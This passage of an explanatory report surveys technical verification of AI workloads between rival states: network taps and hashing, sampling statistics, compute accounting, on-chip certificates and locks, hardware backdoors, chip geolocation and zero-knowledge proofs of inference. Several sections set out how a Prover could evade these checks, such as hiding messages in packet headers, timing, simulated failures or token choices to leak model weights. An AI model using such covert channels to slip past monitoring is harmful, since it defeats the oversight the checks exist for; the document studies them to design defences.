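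The rerun works best on chips like the Prover's, since different hardware can give slightly different outputs. But the Verifier has little reason to trust a copy of the Prover's system. To address this, Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, adds a second tap at the verification facility. This tap passes only the inputs to the copy and compares the copy's outputs with the ones the Prover claimed. Because the copy never receives the claimed outputs, it can't just repeat them.

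### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and four colleagues specify the first tap in much more detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, where they call it the Secure Gateway Device. It would sit on every link between the data centre and the outside world, just behind the point where the centre decrypts incoming traffic. If the traffic stays encrypted inside the building, the device would hash the encrypted version, and the Prover would store the keys with its records so that the verification cluster can decrypt those records later.

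A hash hides data only if the data are hard to guess. A language model typically chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so if each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the Verifier could hash every possible token and find the match. The device's designers calculate that a Verifier with one specialised chip making 200 trillion guesses a second could work out any sequence of fewer than about seven tokens within a month, assuming that only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step. They therefore suggest bundling at least ten tokens together, or hashing about 100 packets at a time.

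Hashing the content of packets would also miss messages hidden in their headers or timing. Each header has technical fields, such as a port number, that the sender can often choose freely. Choosing between port 5000 and port 5001 transmits one bit per connection, which adds up to about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message.

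Whoever chose the random numbers could hide a message in them, so the two sides generate them together by a *coin-flip protocol*. Each side's machine commits to a number before either number is revealed, so neither side can change its number after seeing the other's. The device then combines the two by writing a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match. For example, if the Prover's number is 1011 and the Verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random. The machines prepare these numbers in bulk so that no packet has to wait for one.

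Both sides also need to know that the device is working correctly, but neither trusts the other's electronics. The design therefore uses *passive optical splitters*, pieces of glass fibre that divide a beam of light in two. When the Verifier's hashing processor sends out its hashes, one splitter gives the Prover a copy to check. The timing or physical properties of the light could still carry secrets out, so the Prover's own equipment receives the hashes and retransmits them. A second splitter returns a copy of the retransmitted signal to the Verifier's processor, which checks that the Prover hasn't changed the hashes.

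Cankaya points out that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The splitters remove the need for a jointly trusted chip. They contain no electronics that could be secretly rigged to help one side, and either side can take one to a laboratory and examine it under a microscope. Each side still needs computers that it trusts.

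### How many samples are enough

Repeating all the work would require something like a second data centre, but a random sample is enough to catch regular cheating. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks will include at least one false record is

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Each check misses with probability 1 − p, so all k checks miss with probability (1 − p)^k. If one record in 1,000 is false (p = 0.001), 3,200 checks will all miss about 4% of the time (0.999^3,200), so the Verifier has about a 96% chance of catching the Prover, whatever the size of the data centre.

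In a cluster of 100,000 chips, 0.1% of the work is about what 100 chips can do. To catch a Prover who misreports only 0.01% of the work, the Verifier needs ten times as many checks for the same confidence. It can spread these checks over a year. At 3,200 a month, it would make 38,400 checks, enough to catch steady misreporting at that level about 98% of the time.

The method is much worse at catching a single forbidden act. If only one of a million records is false, 3,200 checks have about a 0.3% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore better suited to a rule about which model serves the public than to a ban on ever answering a particular dangerous question.

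The formula also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false record. If it does so only half the time, the 96% chance of detection falls to about 80%. Technical faults can also make honest work look like cheating. If they prevent one honest record in 1,000 from being reproduced, the Verifier would see about three mismatches in 3,200 checks of an honest Prover's work. It would expect the same number from a Prover who misreported 0.1% of the work and whose equipment never failed. Both sides need to know how often honest work fails the test before the Verifier can treat a few mismatches as evidence of cheating.

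Cankaya argues that modest detection rates can still deter a state that wants to cheat secretly, because it has to escape detection every time. The stored records strengthen this deterrent because the Verifier can examine them again years later with better software, and a violator has to anticipate what that software will find.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Sampling tests only the work that the Prover declared. To find out whether the chips did anything else, the Verifier uses *compute accounting*, which compares the total declared work with the most that the chips could have done. The gateway's designers assume that each of 100,000 chips can produce 2,000 tokens a second, or about 17 trillion tokens a day in total. If the Prover declared 13 trillion for a day, about a quarter of the capacity, equivalent to 25,000 chips, might have been used for undeclared work.

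Those chips may have been idle. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters or other analogue sensors to estimate how much computing took place. But a Prover could also hide spare capacity by exaggerating how long its declared work took. If it reports that a job took an hour, and the same job takes 45 minutes on the same kind of chips in the verification cluster, a quarter of the reported time is unexplained. A real data centre has many innocent reasons to run slower than a small test facility, such as delays in moving data between thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues therefore list predicting a job's efficiency and power draw on a given cluster as an open problem.

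Accounting and sampling depend on each other. Without sampling, a Prover could fill the unexplained hours with invented work. Sampling would force it to use real computations that reproduce correctly and still serve a forbidden purpose. Baker and colleagues call for tests that can detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

### Ways around the gateway

A gateway at the outer link can't detect computing whose results stay inside the building. The designers argue mainly that hidden work is of little use to a Prover who can't get the results out. A large model might be a terabyte, and sending it through a monitored link would leave a record the Prover couldn't explain.

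The Prover might instead hide the model in ordinary answers. The same question can produce slightly different answers on different runs, so the verification cluster has to tolerate small mismatches, and a Prover could use that tolerance to encode information. The designers estimate from earlier tests that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. If the Prover controlled all the outputs of a 200,000-chip cluster running at full capacity, it could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model out in under three days. The designers consider this by far the largest remaining leak. Closing it depends on how exactly engineers can make the computation repeat.

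Slower leaks would remain even then. A Prover could fake hardware failures and encode information in the moment each answer breaks off. The designers calculate that this would carry about 1,000 bits a day at a normal failure rate. Extracting a large model at that rate would take millions of years, but a two-kilobyte description of a software vulnerability would take only about 16 days. The design also does not limit hidden messages sent *into* the data centre, which could look like ordinary questions from users.

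Taps on the links between chips, as in Baker and colleagues' version, could capture the hidden computation itself. But Cankaya notes that these links carry far more data, so tapping them would be more expensive, and that they are sensitive to delay, so cleaning their traffic would slow the chips down. The data are also mostly arrays of numbers, which are hard to interpret without a record of the words the model was processing.

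All of this assumes data can leave only through the gateway. A Prover who controls the building might add a hidden radio, send signals along the power lines or have an employee carry out a hard drive. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters or leaves and of the devices they touch. The Verifier's sensors would listen for suspicious radio signals and sounds, and would send out nothing except an alarm. Inspectors would check the optical parts at random, and the Prover could insist on teams with mixed backgrounds whose members watch one another.

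This raises the same problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. The gateway limits what the Verifier learns from the data, but guards and inspectors inside the building may learn other things, such as its layout, its security routines or who works there. A state that would accept a stream of hashes might still refuse the guards, and without some physical monitoring the hashes prove much less.

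Storage is a smaller obstacle. Under deliberately wasteful assumptions, the designers calculate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out about 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). Hard drives to hold this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The Verifier would need up to 200 petabytes for the hashes, and both sides could save a lot by hashing larger groups of packets. A harder problem is that the Prover has to keep its users' conversations, or the means to recreate them, for as long as the agreement requires, and these archives would attract thieves.

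The design does nothing to find hidden data centres (subgoal 2B). According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, Plan A, a proposed international agreement, argues that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared ones. If both claims are right, hidden sites are a tolerable weakness in an agreement about who leads in AI, but a more serious one in an agreement about weapons, where a hidden project may only need to reach a dangerous level of capability, however late.

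### What engineers have built

The Secure Gateway Device exists only as a design and a Python simulation, which runs at about 39 megabits a second. Its designers estimate that the outgoing traffic of a cluster of 100,000 chips could reach 40 gigabytes a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. They think a small demonstration would take a few engineers a few months, because most of the parts exist. Stock exchanges already use specialised taps to timestamp every trade, and other researchers have built traffic-cleaning devices that handle 100 gigabits a second. But those cleaning devices serve a single owner who trusts them, and using them between two rivals watching each other's equipment would be a harder test.

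The nearest thing to a working version comes from Amodo, a hardware engineering firm.

 

Amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It is also working on separate components, including packet hashing, tap design, power analysis and ways to wipe a chip's memory. The article also describes a testbed that the startup Lucid Computing runs on racks of Nvidia H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification mechanisms. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. The article gives no results from either project.

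| Part of the system | State of development |
|---|---|
| Taps that record and timestamp traffic | In commercial use, for example at stock exchanges |
| Devices that clean headers and timing | Working devices, built for a single trusted owner |
| Complete Secure Gateway Device | Design and software simulation |
| Taps combined with repeated computation | Amodo pilot in progress on one rack |
| Attacks on verification mechanisms | Lucid Computing testbed in operation |
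| Verification cluster with a computer from each side | Design |

The TIME article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the people working on this technology as a small group of engineers. Demand for their work may be growing. Amodo reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

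Much of the current work concerns inference, and the Secure Gateway Device is also designed for a model answering users. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most technical and political effort into verifying inference. Checks on inference could support a pause in which the monitored chips run only approved models. Checks on training are arguably harder to build, but they would let some training continue within agreed limits. They would also need different evidence, because a training run may send little through the outer link until it is finished. Records of intermediate weights, as in Shavit's proposal, could supply some of this evidence.

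In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a non-expert, judges that the new tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm it. David thinks the tools are valuable because they would let the data centres turn back on. David recommends an October interview with Tom Milton, co-founder of Amodo, as a better introduction.

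## Checks built into AI chips, and whether rivals can trust them

AI chips perform all the computing that a gateway on the outer cables would miss, so they could in principle keep a fuller record than any outside device. Baker and colleagues think on-chip checks could eventually verify a Prover's claims with the smallest margin of error. But the Prover operates the chips, and at least one side will usually distrust whoever designed them.

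### How a chip could report on its own work

Many everyday products already contain the basic technology for such checks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, gives the example of iPhones, which use security features in their chips to block unauthorised apps. Google uses similar features to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

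On-chip verification starts with *secure boot*. When a chip starts up, it checks the digital signature on its system software, the basic programs that control the chip, and runs the software only if an approved party has signed it. That party is normally the manufacturer, though Baker and colleagues think a Verifier could sign the software instead if the chips stopped accepting the manufacturer's key.

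System software controls a chip for as long as the software runs, so the approved software could make the chip log its work. The chip would sign the log with an internal private key that the Prover cannot read or copy. Anyone with the matching public key could then confirm that the log came from that chip and that nobody had changed it. Secure boot has to be at least *tamper-evident*, meaning the Prover can't disable it without leaving traces. Confidential computing is optional, but it would let the Verifier test the logged data without seeing them.

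Existing chips collect much of the raw information. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia's H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and data transfers between chips.

### One training job, from declaration to certificate

Suppose a developer has promised not to train models on weapons data, then starts a training job on 10,000 chips. Baker and colleagues outline how a *workload certificate*, a signed record of how a result was produced, could cover the job.

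When the developer loads the job, it attaches a declaration in a fixed format that identifies the job as training and lists where in memory the weights and the training data will be. The developer does not have to declare the code, because the chips receive the code itself.

The system software then compares the declaration with what the chips are doing. In a large training job, the chips repeatedly pool their proposed changes to the weights, so the data in the declared locations should move in that pattern. The software can't reliably identify the model by treating whatever leaves the cluster at the end as the model, because a cheat could hide a second set of weights in a harmless-looking file. Checking only the data that enter isn't enough either, since the developer might generate training data inside the cluster.

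The next step is to test whether the data complies with the rule, here the ban on weapons data. The system software could run the test, or the Verifier could supply a secret test through confidential computing, with the answer limited to a few bits so that the test can't be used to extract the data. The chips could also sign a log of the data for the two sides to examine later in a verification cluster.

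A dishonest developer might run a forbidden job and delete its certificate. To prevent this, each chip could count its certificates with a counter that can only go up, for instance by burning tiny fuses. If the count is 41 and the developer presents 40 certificates, one is missing. The Verifier would send a new random number with each request, and the chip would include it in the signed reply, so the developer could not reuse an old count. Certificates could also state how much computing time each job took, so the Verifier could use compute accounting to look for gaps.

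In a version designed for privacy, the Verifier would see only:

- a signature showing that a genuine chip with approved software issued the certificate
- the type of work, in this case training
- whether the declaration was accurate and the job followed the rule
- the number of certificates and the computing time they cover.

The code, the training data and the weights would stay with the developer.

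Comparing the declaration with the work is the least developed part, because a Prover may disguise its weights and data. A Prover could also connect compliant chips to chips without the logging software and do the hidden work on those. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip require a signed certificate from the others in its cluster.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes early systems from Mithril Security and EQTY Lab that use existing chip security to sign records of training. These records can show what a developer ran, but the developer could still run something else without recording it. An attacker with physical access could also replace a chip's firmware, its lowest-level software, and then disturb the voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature, so that the chip accepts a false one. Petrie and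 Aarne think the method may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. Between states, they see it as a stopgap until engineers develop more trustworthy hardware.

### A guarded module beside the chip

Designers of AI chips may accept weaker security to make the chips faster, but a separate device can be designed to put security first. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called FlexHEG, which seals each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a small *guarantee processor*. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can examine, encrypt and sign the data that pass through, and check them against agreed rules. The processors in many enclosures could combine their records into a single statement, for example that a training run stayed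 below an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount.

The module could be much simpler than the chip it checks. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so a processor that rechecked the work of one unit at a time would need roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power. Petrie and Aarne think a data centre's network cards are a promising place for the module, because the cards already carry the traffic between servers and a data centre can buy them from a different manufacturer than the AI chips.

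How strong the enclosure must be depends on what the Prover is promising. If the Prover only has to account for past work, seals that reveal tampering are enough. But a government that has decided to abandon an agreement openly will not care about broken seals, so a promise about future work is credible only if the enclosure disables the chip before anyone can bypass the module.

One design embeds a conductive mesh in the wall of the enclosure and derives the secret key from the mesh's electrical properties. Drilling through the wall changes those properties and destroys the key, so the module can no longer sign anything. Deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so the enclosure may also need sensors that respond within milliseconds.

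Sealed security processors have existed for decades. Petrie and Aarne found four on sale with the highest rating under the American standard for such devices, and no one had publicly broken any of them. This is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because a hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had managed to obtain. Both accounts could be true if outside researchers had not had a proper chance to attack the four top-rated devices. AI chips are also harder to seal than these processors because they give off much more heat.

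FlexHEG's designers wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build by 2030. They estimated that adding it to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started at the start of 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Attaching modules to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker could detach them more easily.

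Even a perfect module could monitor only the computation. If a model searches a program for security flaws, the module's data cannot show whether the user intends to fix them or exploit them.

### Reporting a violation or preventing it

Besides reporting its work and leaving the response to governments, a chip can block forbidden work itself, which Baker and colleagues call *compliance-locking*. In one version, the chip slows down unless it regularly receives a signed licence, which the Verifier issues after examining the chip's certificates. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building many small security blocks into an AI chip that each check for a valid licence. The blocks include a fresh random number in each licence request so that nobody can reuse an old licence.

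Blocking could deal with hidden data centres (subgoal 2B), because chips in an undeclared building would soon run out of licences. Reporting can't do this, since a hidden data centre would not report. Blocking would also work on terrorists and others whom the threat of punishment does not deter. But it depends on every relevant chip having the lock, so the Verifier would still have to find older chips and watch the factories. A state that can make its own chips could also go back to making them without locks.

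The case against blocking is that a rival could withhold licences during a crisis and shut down hospitals' and banks' AI systems along with the forbidden work. An intruder who stole the licensing keys could do the same. Petrie and colleagues concede that such a global system would have significant potential for abuse. They would require several major states to approve every rule, and would build the tamper detector so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But they also suggest that a chip should stop working if it misses a regular security update, due perhaps every three months. Whoever signs the updates could then still disable chips by withholding updates, though more slowly.

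By contrast, a module that only reports gives states no new means of coercion. Petrie and colleagues argue that reporting alone could sustain an agreement. In their simple game-theoretic model, the agreement is stable if three conditions hold: each side would detect the other's cheating early enough that the cheater has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, both sides see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination, and neither values winning at more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. Governments may not hold those beliefs, but if they do, a lock's extra power may not be worth the suspicion it causes.

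Baker and colleagues propose a compromise in which a small, known group of the Prover's own chips would issue the licences. The Verifier would monitor all communication with these chips, so it would know about every licence, but it could not refuse one.

### Altered chips and hidden backdoors

If a Chinese laboratory uses Nvidia chips to prove something to an American agency, the agency has to consider that the laboratory may have opened some chips, extracted their keys and forged certificates. Nvidia is an American company, so the laboratory also has to consider that the chips may contain a *backdoor*, a hidden way to read its data or shut it down. Using Huawei chips would ease the laboratory's fear but add to the agency's, because Huawei could have included a way to fake the records.

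Past attacks make both fears reasonable. Baker and colleagues recount how, in 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and related chip security. Security can improve, and breaking into an up-to-date iPhone is now much harder than it was in the early 2010s. But manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws in chips they have already made. Replacing four million H100s, about as many data-centre chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

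A deliberate flaw is harder to find than an accidental one. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the risk of malicious hidden circuits mainly in the early stages of design and manufacture, long before a Verifier would see the chip. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check those stages and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection.

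*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which proposes the Secure Gateway Device, cites this survey as a reason to avoid jointly trusted chips. It summarises the survey's finding as applying to a highly capable adversary and lists three kinds of attack, none of which a software update would fix. A supplier could hide something malicious in a block of circuitry that an honest designer buys. A factory could alter the trace chemicals in a few transistors, changing how they behave without visibly changing the layout. Someone who packages the chip could swap one piece of silicon for another.

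Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several techniques, with the strictest checks on the chips that would do the most harm if compromised. Thorough checks are slow, and *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes a general trade-off between how closely a buyer can examine components and how many. Ilhan and colleagues also propose neutral authorities to do the checking. Like the IAEA, such an authority would need both sides' trust.

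### Open designs and destroyed samples

The design of a guarantee processor could be public, because it would not reveal how the AI chip works. Experts from both sides could then search it for backdoors. They would also have to confirm that the manufactured processors match the design. Inspectors could choose some at random, strip them down layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but inspectors can save time by using a separate copy for each layer, or by scanning only the part that handles security.

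This destroys the sample, but the cost need not be prohibitive. If a Prover had altered 1% of its chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). At $30,000 per chip, the sample would cost $9 million. If the manufacturer built the same backdoor into every chip, any sample would contain it. Detection would then depend on whether the inspectors recognised the backdoor, and a larger sample would not help much.

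Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's answer, so that a single dishonest manufacturer could not fake a result. But each additional supplier is another one that might sabotage the device.

Inspectors could monitor the chips already in data centres by adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras used in nuclear safeguards. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but it would be much harder to do this unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's chips. The Secure Gateway Device doesn't need jointly trusted chips, but it doesn't show what happens inside the data centre.

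Baker and colleagues could outline a plausible answer to every problem they identified, and Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is technically feasible. Their analysis can show that no known problem rules out such a device, but a state that has the device in its own buildings and years to study it may find a weakness the designers never considered. Evidence that a finished device would survive that kind of attack would have to come from skilled outsiders trying to break working devices. Security researchers told Baker and colleagues that chip companies seldom invite leading outside laboratories to do this. Standards are also at an early stage. Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab expected to release its first design profile for such hardware in late 2026.

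### How governments treat each other's hardware

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

Those calls led to the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. As drafted, it would require some way to confirm where exported chips are, such as inspections, statements by companies or location signals from the chips.

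The signals rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 30 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. The method depends on the key staying inside the chip, because a smuggler who extracted it could answer from anywhere.

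The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. His account is modest evidence that the checks are technically feasible, but it doesn't show that they would withstand an attack by a state.

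The bill may also produce a weaker check than location signals. In a non-expert's reading of the version that a House committee passed in March, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead. The bill does not require these inspections to be random or at short notice, so a company could move chips before the inspectors arrived. The department would have up to a year to impose a requirement.

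In November, the bill was one of three on chip security that lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. The main one would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet released the defence bill's final text, and no location requirement from the Chip Security Act was in force.

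The United States has similar fears about Chinese hardware. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted to stop authorising devices that contain certain components from Chinese companies it considers a security risk. Chinese experts quoted in *FCC votes to bar devices with components from Chinese firms* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, called the decision political and protectionist. In August, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese models of optical transceivers, which send and receive data over fibre-optic cables in data centres. Officials feared that Chinese firms could use the transceivers to steal data, install malware or disrupt service, according to China Economic Review's summary of the report, *White House drafts ban on Chinese data center devices* (2026). The officials hoped to publish the ban by the end of the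 year, but the FCC could still change or drop it.

These disputes complicate the route Petrie and colleagues expect FlexHEG to take. They think demand for better security and American export controls could fund the early versions, which rival states might later examine and adopt for an agreement. But if the first widely used version enforces American export controls in foreign data centres, China may see every later version as an American tool, whatever its design.

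Trade policy also differs from arms control. The United States gains little security from buying Chinese transceivers, but might gain a lot from an agreement that required a few Chinese devices in its data centres. It could also inspect those devices far more closely than ordinary imports. The Secure Gateway Device would need this kind of exception too, because the Verifier's hashing processor would connect to the Prover's fibre-optic cables, where American officials already fear Chinese parts.

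## Tests of cryptographic proofs and repeated computation

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid many of these disputes over hardware, because the Verifier can check it on its own computer, regardless of who made the chips that produced it. The obstacle has been the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best such proofs for language models as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced in November, reduces the slowdown to less than 100-fold. Rerunning the model takes far less computation than producing a proof, but whoever does it must handle the secret weights, and two honest runs of the same model can give different answers.

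### From weights to equations

The Prover first publishes a commitment to its weights. This works like a hash commitment, except that the Prover can later prove statements about the weights without revealing them.

The next step is to write the model's computation as equations. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results. Suppose a tiny part of a model has inputs 5 and 6 and four weights, which give two outputs:

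2 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 16

3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39

A real model has billions of such steps, along with some that are harder to write as equations. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) adapts a DeepSeek model for these proofs and covers several of the harder steps, including softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, and SiLU, which applies a curved function to each number. Designers can often replace a curve with a table of allowed inputs and outputs, then prove that each pair they used is in the table.

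Checking every equation would take as long as running the model, so the Verifier checks random combinations of them. Suppose the Prover falsely claims that the second output is 40. The Verifier multiplies the first equation by 7 and the second by 11, then adds them. The combined weights are 47 and 51, so the correct total is 47 × 5 + 51 × 6 = 541. The Prover's claimed outputs give 7 × 16 + 11 × 40 = 552, so the claim is false. A false claim passes only if its errors cancel out, which almost never happens when the multipliers come from a large enough range.

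The Prover has to commit to its claims before it knows the multipliers. It can do this without a live exchange by computing the multipliers from a hash of everything it has already committed to, so that changing a claim also changes the multipliers. The Verifier can see the weights in this example, but a zero-knowledge proof would hide them by mixing random numbers into whatever it reveals, much as the secret preload hid a warhead's design. The Verifier would then learn that the equations hold without learning the weights.

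Some systems split the proof into parts. *NANOZK* produces a separate proof for each layer, one of the successive stages of a model's computation. The proofs also have to show that each layer used the previous layer's output as its input; otherwise the Prover could combine parts of different runs. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole answer, token by token.

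### What FlashProve can do

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from the universities EPFL and MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. The model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, and the work of making a proof grows with the number used. FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has finished answering, so it can process many tokens and requests together.

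Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one Nvidia H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that a batch of 24 requests takes about 221 seconds, or roughly nine seconds each, compared with about a minute for a request on its own.

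For comparison, one earlier system needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 13 billion parameters, according to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In August, the company Attestable reported proving 53 tokens a second on one H100 with Google's Gemma 4 31B, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that outsiders could not rerun its tests. Anthropic has published FlashProve's code, so outsiders can check its figures.

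According to Pogorelec, a proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The ratio rises with load because a busy server spends less GPU time on each token. The comparison is imperfect because the proofs used a version of Maverick that stores its weights in 4 bits each, on one H100, while the ordinary runs used an 8-bit version on eight H100s. If a company could serve the 4-bit version with less GPU time than the 8-bit one, the true ratio would be higher than these figures suggest. The ratio also leaves out the 24 processor cores and 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory that FlashProve needs.

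With a cost of 70 to 95 times ordinary inference, few companies would prove every answer. Proving a random sample costs

extra cost = share of answers proved × cost of a proof relative to an answer

so proving 1% of answers would add 0.7 to 0.95 times the normal computing bill, nearly doubling it. Proving 0.1% would add 7% to 9.5%.

A Verifier who only wants to catch regular cheating needs far fewer proofs. If the answers are short, one H100 running at FlashProve's speed could complete 3,200 checks in about eight hours, which would probably be enough to catch a Prover who falsifies one record in 1,000. The Prover must not be able to change its answers after learning which ones it has to prove. Hashes from a network tap could ensure this, or inspectors could pose as customers, keep the answers they receive and demand proofs later. Posing as customers would also mean the Verifier doesn't have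 to read other users' conversations, but it would fail if the Prover could recognise the inspectors' accounts.

For an agreement between governments, cost may matter less than FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens per request. An AI agent can read and write far more than that in a single task. A Prover could use the approved model for short requests and a different one for long tasks, and proofs of the short answers would not reveal the substitution.

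The researchers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol accepts honest proofs, rejects false ones except with negligible probability, and keeps the weights secret. They wrote one verifier in Lean as a reference and a faster one for everyday use, and the two agreed on every test proof. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. The software that makes the proofs has not been formally checked. A bug there could not make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak information about the weights.

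The Verifier normally also has to know a model's architecture (the number and size of its layers and how they connect) to know which equations to check. Maverick's architecture is public, but a company may regard that of its best model as a trade secret.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Anthropic calls FlashProve "intermediate progress". According to a Ukrainian article about the release (Syzov, 2026), neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules that slow AI development, and Razzaq says one possible use is confirming that hardware is serving users. But a proof shows only that someone computed an answer with certain weights. It doesn't show which chips did the work or what else they did that day, so the Verifier would still need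 compute accounting.

### Why honest runs can disagree

Repeating an answer takes much less computing than proving it. The Verifier's computer already has the whole answer, so it can check all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a match.

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums into parts, and the order can vary with the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chip is handling.

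Tiny rounding differences between chips can change which word a language model produces. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server usually picks one with a random number. Suppose random numbers below 0.500 give the word "safe" and those just above give "secure". On another chip, rounding moves the boundary to 0.501. If the random number is 0.5005, the first chip produces "secure" and the second "safe", and the two answers may differ completely from then on. To avoid this, the Verifier's computer can follow the Prover's answer word by word and check at each point whether the model could have chosen that word.

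A dishonest Prover can exploit this uncertainty. If the Verifier accepts any plausible word, the Prover can choose between two plausible words to send a secret 0 or 1, then attribute the choice to chance. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) address this by having both sides use the same random numbers, so an honest rerun should choose the same word almost every time, with exceptions only near a boundary. In a hypothetical example where every token offers a free choice between two words, a 1,000-token answer could carry 1,000 secret bits. If only one token in 100 is close enough to a boundary to allow that choice, the same answer could carry about 10.

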